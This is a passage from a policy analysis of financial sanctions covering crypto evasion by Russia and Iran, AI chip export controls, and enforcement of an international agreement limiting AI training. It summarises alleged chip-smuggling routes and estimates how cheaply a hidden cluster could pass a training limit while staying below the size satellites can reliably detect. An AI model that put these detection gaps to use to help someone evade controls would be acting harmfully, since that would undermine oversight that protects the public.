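Fradkov's $140 billion figure is compatible with the analytics firm Elliptic's finding that sanctions had almost stopped activity in the token, because Fradkov gave a total since the launch and Elliptic described recent activity. Staunstrup (2026), in *Rysslands hemliga betalsystem omsätter mer än Swish, trots sanktionerna*, compared the two and wrongly concluded that both could not be right.

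Western governments have kept adding sanctions. In July 2026 the EU extended its transaction ban to 14 crypto platforms in Georgia, Panama, the UAE, the Marshall Islands, Kyrgyzstan and Belarus, according to Walkers' *EU CryptoReg Roundup July 2026* (2026). The United States sanctioned the wider A7 network in October, Radio Svoboda reported. Russian officials joined A7's supervisory council the same month, which suggests that Moscow intends to keep the network running.

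A7A5 would be a poor way to pay for a large order of AI chips. A $500 million purchase would have equaled nearly eight days of the token's entire net flow in early 2026, or more than two months at the lower rate after Grinex closed. The buyer would also have had to find $500 million of USDT to exchange for its A7A5, and investigators could have watched the transfers.

### How firms estimate illicit volume

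According to ChainCatcher, the analytics firm Chainalysis estimated that illicit addresses received $154 billion of cryptocurrency in 2025. At least $104 billion of that went to sanctioned people and companies, 700% more than in 2024. Chainalysis's competitor TRM put the year's total at about $158 billion, according to *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia*, a paper from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM.

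To get such totals, analysts identify addresses that belong to the same owner. They look for addresses that spend money together, make small test payments to an exchange to see where the money goes, and use the addresses that OFAC publishes. Then they add up what the identified addresses received. This method counts payments by recipient, regardless of purpose, so a Russian student who buys $200 of USDT on a sanctioned exchange adds to the total just as an arms importer does.

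The totals therefore grow whenever a government sanctions another busy exchange. PISM attributes TRM's high figure partly to the listing of the A7 network and better identification of its addresses. Chainalysis attributed $93.3 billion of transactions to A7A5 alone. If its $104 billion total includes all of that, every other sanctioned party together received about $11 billion, slightly less than the roughly $13 billion that the reported growth rate implies for 2024. Most of the apparent sharp increase in sanctions evasion would then come from one token whose volume was largely circular.

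Chainalysis, TRM and Elliptic sell software and services to governments, banks and exchanges, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the problem is large and that their data can help customers address it. Outsiders cannot fully check how the firms assign addresses to owners, although anyone can verify the transfers. Their work has practical value, as Elliptic's help in the Garantex case showed, but it is better evidence about particular addresses than about the size of the problem worldwide.

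### Iran's central bank and its USDT

Iran's central bank bought at least $507 million of USDT in April and May 2025, according to Elliptic, which relied on leaked documents and its own tracing. Until June 2025, most of the tokens went to an Iranian exchange, according to Bloomberg's *Iran Turns to Crypto Assets to Offset Rial Crisis, Report Says* (2026). Selling USDT for rials on the exchange takes rials off the market and so supports their price, much as selling dollars does for a central bank with ordinary reserves.

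The exchange was probably Nobitex, which the US Treasury later accused of giving the central bank access to hundreds of millions of dollars in stablecoins. Nobitex lost $90 million to hackers on June 18, 2025. That month Tether froze about $37 million linked to the central bank, according to CoinGape's *How Iran’s Central Bank Acquired $507M in Tether’s USDT*, and the bank's money later moved through services that transfer value between blockchains, which makes it harder to trace.

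The freezes grew much larger during the war. Fox Business' *Treasury freezes $344M in crypto* reported one freeze in spring 2026, and by June the total was nearly $500 million, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iran’s Largest Digital Asset Exchange*. Also in June, OFAC listed Nobitex and three other Iranian exchanges. Nobitex received more than half of the cryptocurrency flowing into Iran in 2025, and two of the others, Wallex and Bitpin, received another 22%.

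In early August OFAC also listed Shelbit, an exchange with companies in Georgia and the UAE. OFAC traced only about $1 million in one direction and $2 million in the other between Shelbit and the Revolutionary Guards, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Crypto Exchanges Funding Iran’s IRGC and Enabling Illicit Finance*. Dubai's crypto regulator had acted against Shelbit's Emirati company in January 2025 and again in July 2026, but the company stayed open.

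On August 24, Operation Economic Outcast exposed foreigners who operate in Iran's digital asset sector to secondary sanctions, though OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(i) of Executive Order 13902* (2026) does not define the sector. The law firm Steptoe notes that OFAC can also sanction a foreigner who knowingly takes part in a significant sale of goods or services for use in the sector. A Turkish exchange that regularly traded with Nobitex would be at risk, and a Chinese company that sold computers for mining bitcoin in Iran might be too.

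The change matters more for suppliers of equipment and software than for exchanges. OFAC had already listed Nobitex and the other exchanges for operating in Iran's financial sector, but suppliers are harder to describe as financial companies.

All these sums are small beside Iran's foreign trade. Iran's customs agency reported about $130 billion of trade in the year to March 2025, not counting crude oil, and oil exports would add perhaps $38 billion. The central bank's known purchases were about 0.3% of that total. A shipping broker whom the US Treasury sanctioned in August had handled more than $100 million of cryptocurrency payments for oil since 2023, or roughly 0.2% of the value of Iran's oil exports in 2023 alone. Chainalysis put Iran's entire crypto economy at about $7.8 billion in 2025, or nearly 5% of its trade, but much of that belonged to ordinary Iranians protecting their savings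 from the falling rial. Exchange houses and their front companies still move far more of Iran's trade money than cryptocurrency does.

Stablecoins can still be valuable to Iran when a bank refuses a particular payment. In a currency crisis, half a billion dollars the government can spend quickly may be more useful than several billion locked up in foreign accounts.

### The GENIUS Act and American reach

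The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, sets the first federal rules for companies that issue dollar stablecoins in the United States. An issuer must hold at least one dollar of cash, bank deposits, short-term government debt or similar safe assets for each dollar of tokens, and publish the composition of its reserves every month. It may not pay interest to holders. It must be technically able to freeze tokens and must do so when it receives a lawful order. American trading platforms may not offer a foreign company's stablecoin unless that company can and does obey such orders.

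The act treats issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a rule proposed jointly with OFAC, would set out the programs issuers need to detect laundering and comply with sanctions. The accounting firm BDO expects the final rule to take effect by January 18, 2027.

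These duties could give Washington a more precise tool than it has against foreign banks. If an Iranian front company keeps $5 million at a large Chinese bank, the Treasury has to threaten the bank with sanctions it is reluctant to impose. If the company keeps the money in USDT, Tether can freeze it without harming anyone else, and there is no Chinese bank that Beijing could order not to comply. According to a prize essay published by the Banque de France (2025), Iranian companies that use cryptocurrency evade US sanctions and weaken the rial, but they also strengthen the dollar's position, because most stablecoins track the dollar.

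The precision of a freeze depends on knowing who owns the address, and a front company can create a new address in seconds for free, while opening another bank account takes weeks and requires documents. Stablecoins also let people without access to a dollar account hold something very like dollars, so a sanctioned company that no bank would serve gains from them even if it sometimes loses money to a freeze.

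If freezes became frequent, sanctioned users could move their savings into bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it, or into tokens like A7A5. But bitcoin's price swings make it risky to hold between payments, and A7A5 has few buyers outside Russia's networks. Most evaders have so far preferred USDT despite the freezes, probably because their suppliers accept it.

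## Financial sanctions on AI chips, computing power and data centers

The United States has used financial sanctions against Iran's oil sales and Russia's arms purchases, but it controls AI technology mainly through export licensing. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips companies may send to which countries and customers.

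Export controls mostly apply to products, whereas financial sanctions apply to people or companies. For example, a distributor in Singapore needs an American license to sell 1,000 advanced Nvidia chips to a developer in Shanghai. A factory in Taiwan made the chips, but it used American technology, so the controls still apply. Paying in yuan would keep the money out of New York, but the sale would still be illegal without the license.

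If OFAC put the developer on the SDN list instead, the developer would have trouble paying for anything abroad, including cooling equipment that needs no license. It could still buy Chinese chips with yuan.

A company can face export controls without facing financial sanctions. The Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, so suppliers needed a license to sell it American technology. The listing did not freeze Huawei's assets or bar banks from processing its payments.

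### What Commerce expects of banks

Banks can break export law by financing illegal exports. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone, anywhere, to finance or service an item if they know that someone has exported it illegally or is about to. The US Commerce Department explained how this applies to banks in October 2024. Paul, Weiss' *Commerce's BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance* notes that this was apparently the first time Commerce had formally indicated that it could act directly against American and foreign banks. Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2024), in *BIS Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions, Highlighting Compliance Considerations for Non-Exporters*, point out that the guidance created no new legal duty but implicitly raised the standard for banks' compliance.

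General Prohibition 10 is narrower than a sanctions listing in that a bank violates it only if it knows about the illegal export, while a bank can violate OFAC's rules by mistake. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that the export is illegal, so a bank cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

WTTL's *BIS Issues GP 10 Guidance to Financial Institutions* quotes Matthew Axelrod, then the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, as saying that "every single" export has a related financial transaction. But few banks see enough of the transaction to judge it. A bank that finances a shipment may have the contract, the invoice and a certificate naming the final user, while a correspondent bank in New York usually sees only two company names and an amount.

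American banks must also report suspicious payments to FinCEN. In *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), the two agencies extended earlier warnings about Russia to the rest of the world and told banks to scrutinize payments for AI chips and graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that does most AI computing. The warning signs include a buyer with almost no web presence, a price far above the market, a last-minute change in a payment's route, and a product that "does not fit the purchaser's line of business."

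### A real estate company that bought GPUs

A Florida case from 2025 fits that last warning sign closely. In November of that year, federal prosecutors in Tampa unsealed an indictment of four people for smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Two of them owned Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that, according to the indictment, had never done any real estate business. Prosecutors alleged that the scheme worked like this:

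1. Money arrived by wire transfer from China. The transfers totaled more than $3.89 million.
2. Janford bought GPUs from a supplier in Alabama, whose owner was one of the four defendants.
3. The group shipped the chips abroad and lied about where they were going. They used Malaysia and Thailand as stops on the way to China.

Between October 2024 and January 2025, the group allegedly got 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China in two exports. It then tried to send ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100 chips, and 50 of the newer H200 chips, but investigators stopped both attempts.

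In the second step, one American company paid another, so the supplier's bank had little reason to think about exports. Janford's bank had more reason for suspicion, because it could see a real estate company receiving money from China and spending it on computer hardware. Banks must keep suspicious activity reports confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether such a report exposed the scheme. The transfers gave prosecutors a record of who had paid for the chips, and the prosecutors added money-laundering charges to the smuggling charges.

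Other smugglers have handled much more money. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, and investigators traced more than $50 million in wire transfers from China.

### The October 2026 sanctions

On October 19, 2026, the United States imposed financial sanctions on five Chinese entities over the theft of Google's AI secrets. One was Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a startup founded by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Another was MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm that gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The other three are linked to MiraclePlus, and two of them are its yuan investment funds.

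According to the State Department, Ding had claimed that his company could replicate Google's AI infrastructure. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported.

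The sanctions rest on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. It covers foreigners who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of American trade secrets, and requires the president to choose at least five penalties from a list. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists the five penalties for each MiraclePlus fund. They freeze its property under American jurisdiction and forbid Americans to deal with it, except to import goods. They also ban bank transfers and currency trades under American jurisdiction, large American purchases of its shares or debt, and American loans of more than $10 million a year. A temporary license lets companies wind down some existing business until January 19, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret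 Theft* (2026).

These are primary sanctions, so none of the five penalties threatens a Chinese bank that keeps yuan accounts for MiraclePlus. A fund that raises and invests yuan does not need New York banks for its ordinary business. The sanctions probably matter more to the startups MiraclePlus has backed. OFAC normally treats a company as blocked only if blocked owners hold at least half of it, and an incubator usually holds far less. But an American investor may still avoid a startup with a sanctioned shareholder, and MiraclePlus could have trouble selling its stakes to Americans.

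The act could be used against a violator of an AI agreement only if theft was involved. It might cover a company that stole an American developer's model and trained it further, but it would not cover one that trained its own model above an agreed limit.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

A Chinese company that cannot legally import a chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia. Its engineers send their data and code over the internet, and the chip never enters China. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule to restrict this, and it took effect three days later.

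The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose parent is based, in Macau or a place under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. Commerce calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which makes about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Chinese customers would reach it by renting less than 1% of a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

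The rule counts linked data centers together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting chips among them. It also covers chips that were already abroad if their use changes. Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." Commerce also began requiring licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

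This works much like a secondary sanction, except that a data center operator risks losing chips instead of dollar accounts. A Malaysian operator may be free under Malaysian law to rent computing power to a Chinese developer, but Washington can make it choose between that customer and its next shipment from Nvidia. Suppose the operator earns $50 million from Chinese customers and expects to earn $500 million from data centers that need new American chips. It should drop the Chinese customers if it thinks keeping them carries more than a 10% chance of losing its chip supply. As with banks, the threat is weak against an operator that has all the chips it wants or can buy them elsewhere.

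BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, although Commerce normally writes export rules. Treasury and Commerce had been arguing over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Chinese customers Nvidia chips located in Southeast Asian data centers. American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed also diverted chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion.

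Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Commerce and the Justice Department replied that Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. If Trump was right, fear of Chinese retaliation held back export controls, much as it protected China's largest banks in the Iran campaign. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry has already warned of countermeasures against the new rule.

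American policy on chips has also changed direction several times. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chip exports to China. The November rule formally repealed most of a worldwide licensing plan the Biden administration issued in its last days. A lender deciding whether to finance a data center for ten years therefore cannot easily predict which customers will still be allowed three years from now.

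### Paying for a cluster of 100,000 chips

Suppose a company wants to build a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia and rent it to AI developers. It sets up a separate company to borrow much of the money, pay builders and equipment suppliers in stages, and repay the lenders from the rent.

The table gives rough estimates based on prices for large projects in 2025 and 2026. They assume that each chip costs $40,000 to $70,000, including its share of servers and networking, and that the site draws 200 megawatts and costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt to build. They also assume that electricity costs 5 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that insurance costs 0.15% to 0.4% of the project's value each year, and that customers rent 80% of the available hours at $2 to $5 per chip per hour.

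| Payment | Rough amount | Usual currency | Ways to avoid dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips, servers and networking** | $4–7 billion | Dollars | Yuan for Chinese chips; an intermediary for others |
| **Construction, cooling and electrical equipment** | $2–3 billion | Local currency, with dollars or euros for some imports | Yuan for Chinese contractors and equipment |
| **Land** | $5–200 million | Local currency | None needed; a government may provide the land |
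| **Electricity** | $90–175 million a year | Local currency | None needed |
| **Interest on $5 billion of loans or bonds** | $250–500 million a year | Dollars, if the lenders are international | Yuan loans from state banks, or state funds |
| **Insurance** | $10–40 million a year | Local currency, with dollars for much of the reinsurance | A state insurer, or no insurance |
| **Rent from cloud customers** | $1.4–3.5 billion a year | Dollars | Yuan from Chinese customers |

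The cluster would cost about $6 billion to $10 billion before it earned anything. Roughly two thirds of that would go to chips and the equipment around them, the purchases most likely to require dollars. If the same company built the cluster in China with Chinese chips and a loan from a state bank, it could pay for almost everything in yuan.

China's government has enough money for projects of this size. In 2024 it set up a third state investment fund for the chip industry with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), which would be enough to build at least four such clusters. The fund is meant to finance chipmaking rather than data centers, but its size suggests that a shortage of dollars would not stop a project Beijing considered important.

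### Sellers, lenders, insurers and customers

An order for 100,000 chips is hard to hide because few companies can supply them. The Florida group would have had to repeat its two successful exports 250 times to export that many. Export controls already cover the chipmaker, so financial sanctions would be most useful against the established resellers and server assemblers between it and the buyer. The main substitute is a Chinese chip, which generally does less work for the same electricity. Controls on sellers also hurt companies that have done nothing wrong. For example, a Brazilian hospital group that wants its own AI servers may now have to wait for an American license because smugglers have used other buyers in the region.

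Lenders know more about a project than almost anyone else outside it, because before paying out they ask who owns the company, who will rent the chips and when the equipment will arrive. Some take the chips as security, as lenders to the cloud company CoreWeave did for a $2.3 billion loan in 2023. Construction loans are usually paid out in stages, so threatening the lenders with sanctions could stop a half-built cluster. But large developers can pay from their own profits, and a state bank with little dollar business can replace a commercial one. Stopping a loan would also hurt builders waiting to be paid and investors who hold the project's bonds, and it might frighten lenders to other AI companies.

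An insurer also knows a site's location, value and equipment, which could help inspectors find an undeclared data center. Withdrawing insurance would hurt a data center less than it hurt Iran's oil trade. Ports and refineries may refuse an uninsured tanker because a spill could cost them billions, while a fire in a data center mostly harms its owner. Commercial lenders usually require insurance, so losing it could put a borrower in default, but a government that owned the data center could accept the risk.

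If a violator rents computing power from a cloud operator, the operator can cut it off within minutes by closing its account, which is faster than any other measure on this list. But the operator has to know who the customer is, and a developer can rent through a shell company or split its work among several clouds. Splitting a large training run makes it slower and more complicated, so this workaround is better for running finished models than for training new ones.

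If the operator is the violator, Washington can reduce its income by threatening its customers with sanctions. Those customers may include hospitals, universities and startups that know nothing about the forbidden training. They would need time to move their data, and cutting them off suddenly could do more harm to them than to the operator.

### After the chips are installed

Sanctions cannot recover chips that a buyer has already paid for and installed. By then the buyer has spent the $6 billion to $10 billion, and running the cluster takes mainly electricity and staff, which the buyer pays for in local currency. A training run of three or four months could easily finish before a bank responded to a warning letter.

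Sanctions would make repairs harder, but a data center would lose computing power slowly. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty GPUs and their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. That is a yearly rate of about 9 faults per 100 chips, and many of the faults needed only a restart or a minor repair. Even if 9% of the chips in a 100,000-chip cluster failed for good every year and the owner could replace none of them, about 75,000 would still work after three years. An owner who expected sanctions could also buy spare chips in advance.

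Sanctions would have more influence over a long series of training runs than over the one that prompted them, because they would make it harder for a violator to expand. AI developers have been replacing and enlarging their clusters every year or two, and a violator that could not buy or finance the next cluster would fall behind competitors that could.

The financial effect of sanctions depends on who paid for the cluster and whether its operator rents it out. An operator that borrowed $5 billion would owe roughly $340 million to $675 million a year in interest and electricity. If sanctions drove away three quarters of its customers, its rental income would fall to between $350 million and $875 million, so it might be unable to pay its lenders. The lenders could seize the chips and sell or rent them to someone else. A developer that used its own money and trained only its own models would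 not face this risk, because it would have no debt or rental income.

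## Dollar sanctions against a state or company that breaks an AI agreement

Financial sanctions could strain a violator that borrowed to build its data center, but an AI agreement would first have to establish who may impose them and when. One of the most detailed drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit. MIRI's researchers believe that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform, which is about a third of what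 the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. They would also declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and open it to inspectors.

### What the drafts provide

Article XI of the MIRI draft lets the Executive Council "Call for sanctions" if it finds a violation. Article XII lets members sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware as a last resort to stop anyone, member or not, from building superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they must first try other measures, such as "Trade restrictions or economic sanctions" and "Asset restrictions".

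Members can ignore a call for sanctions, and neither article mentions banks. The draft has no rule on whether a bank in Dubai, for example, must close a violator's account, and it sets no penalty for keeping the account open. The closest provision is Article VIII, which forbids members to assist prohibited research by "funding" it.

The draft has no explicit rule for third parties either. According to MIRI's *Summary*, Article I requires members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against countries that have not joined. That wording would arguably stop China or the European Union, if either joined, from using a blocking law to protect companies that deal with a non-member, but it would not cover sanctions against a fellow member.

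Cyber and military action must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ended, but there are no terms for lifting sanctions, so members need not drop theirs. Banks may stay away even after sanctions end, as they did in the Banco Delta Asia case, so a workable agreement would probably have to give them written assurances like those Russia received in 2007.

Another proposal would let middle powers (countries weaker than the United States and China) begin without either of them. It ties each forbidden step in AI development to a penalty that all members would impose together. The penalties escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Bankers could anticipate the next penalty, whereas Bessent would not give them a timeline for his Iran campaign. But the proposal's published summary includes no rule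 for foreign banks or terms for lifting sanctions.

Some plans rely less on finance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators seize illicit chips and fine data centers.

### Four possible violators

| Violator | Who would impose the measure | Who would have to comply | What they would risk | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
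| **Company using a foreign shell firm** | OFAC, with the host government if it cooperates | The shell firm's bank, chip resellers and cloud operators | Dollar accounts and chip supplies | Iran's front companies |
| **Small state with a secret data center** | The United States, China and other members together | Foreign banks that serve the state's banks, and equipment suppliers | Dollar accounts and access to members' markets | North Korea after 2005 |
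| **China** | The United States, perhaps with Europe and Japan | China's largest banks and their foreign partners | Dollar accounts if they refuse; Chinese business if they obey | Chinese banks in the 2026 Iran campaign |
| **United States** | Europe, China and others, under their own laws | Their own banks, chipmakers and cloud customers | The American market and their dollar accounts | Europe's resistance to US sanctions on Iran in 2018 |

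A shell firm's bank would probably close the account once it learned who owned the firm, but it might learn too late to stop a chip purchase. Iran's front companies make payments for years, which gives investigators many chances to notice them, while a chip buyer might need to make only a few payments.

Investigators would also have to establish who was responsible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists as unsolved problems how to determine whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame, and whether a government was behind a company's violation. If the country hosting the chips belonged to the agreement, its police could shut them down. Dollar sanctions would matter most if that country had not joined or was protecting the company.

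MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as models of how other countries can respond to states outside the agreement, but both cases are discouraging. Scher and colleagues themselves acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program. Even FDD (2025), which wants Washington to use secondary sanctions more aggressively, concludes that American pressure has failed mainly at keeping hostile states from acquiring the means to wage war.

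A small state's data center might still be easier to stop than a bomb program, because it needs chips that very few companies can make. Here the coalition would also include China, whose traders and small banks gave Iran its main way around American sanctions. Cutting off a small state's banks would do the United States little harm, so bankers would probably believe the threat. The threat would be strongest against a state with a large international banking sector.

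The small state might also be a front for someone else. MIRI warns that members could secretly move their research to countries outside the agreement. If the real customer were an American or Chinese developer, sanctions on the host state would leave that developer free to look for another host.

If Washington sanctioned China, it would face the same dilemma over large banks as in the Iran campaign. Beijing might also consider the AI project vital to its survival, and China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that "no amount of economic pain" will make a state give up an interest it treats as existential.

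### The Council's veto

The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. Either could therefore block a call for sanctions against itself, as well as the challenge inspection that might produce the evidence. If the case were appealed to the UN Security Council, either country could use its veto there.

The draft does not stop a member from imposing sanctions alone, and both governments would gather their own intelligence. An American president with good evidence could use IEEPA against a Chinese developer without asking the Council.

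But foreign bankers would then have only Washington's word that a violation had occurred, much as in the Banco Delta Asia case. Their governments would also have less reason to cooperate. China's blocking rules exempt measures "provided for" in treaties it has joined, and Beijing could argue that sanctions the Council never called for do not qualify.

The drafters could fix this by excluding an accused member from the vote or by making some penalties automatic. Either change would make the threat more credible but might keep the United States and China from joining. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) considers an agreement whose members cannot switch off each other's chips, and concludes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, since they would face only minor material penalties.

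### A cluster that costs $500,000

The MIRI draft sets its limit for undeclared clusters at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A purchase of that size would hardly stand out in payment monitoring. The average CHIPS payment in 2025 was more than six times as large. If the buyer had split the bill in half, each payment would also have fallen below the cutoff in FinCEN's analysis of Iranian shadow banking in 2024.

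Such a small cluster is not very dangerous by itself. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their theoretical speed would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. The table extends their estimate to larger clusters, assuming that cost and speed rise in proportion to the number of chips. In practice, speed per chip falls somewhat as clusters grow.

| H100 chips | Approximate cost | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
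|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 2 years |
| 160 | $5 million | 73 days |
| 1,600 | $50 million | 7 days |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 28 hours |

A violator could break the training limit within about a week using $50 million worth of chips. Investigators found roughly that amount in wire transfers from China to the Texas smuggler Alan Hao Hsu.

Satellites would not reliably find a cluster of this size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellite surveillance works well down to about 10,000 H100s and may fail below that. Financial records might help to detect smaller clusters, particularly when purchases run to tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include financial intelligence, and MIRI's draft agreement is not one of the two. In their notes to the draft, however, Scher and colleagues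 suggest tracing chips through distributors' sales records and other financial information. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adds that investigators could combine such information with customs data.

Monitoring new payments would not find chips bought years ago. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies or to owners in China, but hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, have no known owner.

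The limit would probably also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that each year developers need only a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same level of AI capability. Unless the agreement's ban on research slowed that trend, a dangerous cluster would soon cost much less, and its payments would be even harder to pick out.

### Weeks of training, months of sanctions

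Banks can react to a threat of sanctions within weeks, as Turkish banks did in early 2024, but governments take much longer to give in. Iran reached its interim nuclear deal almost two years after Congress passed the main law against its oil sales.

Under the MIRI draft, a member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If a challenge inspection is then requested, the member must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval. These deadlines are very short for diplomats, but a developer with 1,600 H100s could still pass the training limit before the Council finished its work and before any bank received a warning letter.

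Scher and colleagues would let members skip sanctions in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". A member that discovered a large training run already under way would probably invoke that exception and move straight to sabotage or force.

Sanctions would have more time to work while a violator was still buying chips and building data centers. Finke cites Epoch AI data showing that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt site is 12 months. During that period, threats to lenders and equipment suppliers could delay the project. But someone would have to discover the project early, and a small cluster can go into an existing building.

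A member could also leave the agreement openly. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters. Finke recommends only four months, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Four months would leave very little time for economic pressure to change a government's mind.

The threat of sanctions could still influence a developer before it started a prohibited training run. A company that sold AI services worldwide might not risk years without foreign customers for one run. But a government that expected the run to give it lasting military superiority might decide that it could tolerate the sanctions or would soon be strong enough to have them removed.

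### What a coalition without the United States could do

If the United States broke the agreement, nobody could use dollar sanctions against it, because the accounts that banks use to clear dollar payments are in New York and OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, answers to the president. Other members would have to restrict whatever passed through their own territory.

The EU could order SWIFT to disconnect American banks, as it did with Iranian banks in 2012. This would hardly affect an AI developer in Texas, since American banks can pay one another over Fedwire and CHIPS without SWIFT. European banks would suffer sooner, because they use SWIFT to send payment instructions to New York. The US government could also threaten SWIFT with sanctions, as it did in 2018.

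The EU has firmer control over its own currency. Most large euro payments settle through systems in Europe, including one that the eurozone's central banks run, and the EU could bar an American developer from using them. The developer would lose much of its European income but could still pay for electricity, staff and most chips in dollars.

Seizing assets would not achieve much either, because the American government, unlike Russia's in 2022, keeps relatively little money abroad. Members could sell their US government bonds, though that would reduce the value of any they still held.

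Controlling the supply of chips would hurt an American developer more. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of those chips, and two of the three main suppliers of the memory they use are South Korean. If the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments all restricted supply, they could stop an American developer from expanding, but they could not switch off the chips it already had.

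South Korea and Taiwan would take a big risk by doing so, because they rely on American military support and their chip companies earn much of their income from American customers. Washington could offer each country a separate deal or threaten its banks. It could also sanction the agreement's officials, as it did with judges of the International Criminal Court.

The middle-power proposal is meant to reduce these risks by spreading the harm from retaliation among all members. It would take effect only once they represented at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU and Japan together come close to the output threshold but have only about 7% of the world's people. They would need India or several other populous countries, many of which have been reluctant to join Western sanctions.

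The researchers at Forethought suggest that countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea bargain with another source of leverage, the help the United States needs from them to stay ahead of China. That need might also persuade Washington to observe an agreement, but only if its allies were willing to withhold help while China was still competing. If China had joined and was complying, the threat would be weaker because Washington would need its allies less.

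A coalition without the United States would do better against a smaller violator. Europe has sanctioned banks in China, Kyrgyzstan and several other countries for helping Russia. In 2025 the International Working Group on Russian Sanctions urged Europe to take the lead on sanctions as American support for Ukraine weakened. A small state that sold mainly to Europe and borrowed in euros might give in to European pressure alone. But Washington could keep the state's dollar accounts open if it opposed the measures.

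### Would shared fear make enforcement unnecessary?

Some researchers think an agreement on superintelligence would need very little enforcement. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing could lead to war or to losing control of the technology, so rational governments would rather hold back if they expected their rivals to do the same. They call this a trust dilemma, as opposed to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating even if the other is honest.

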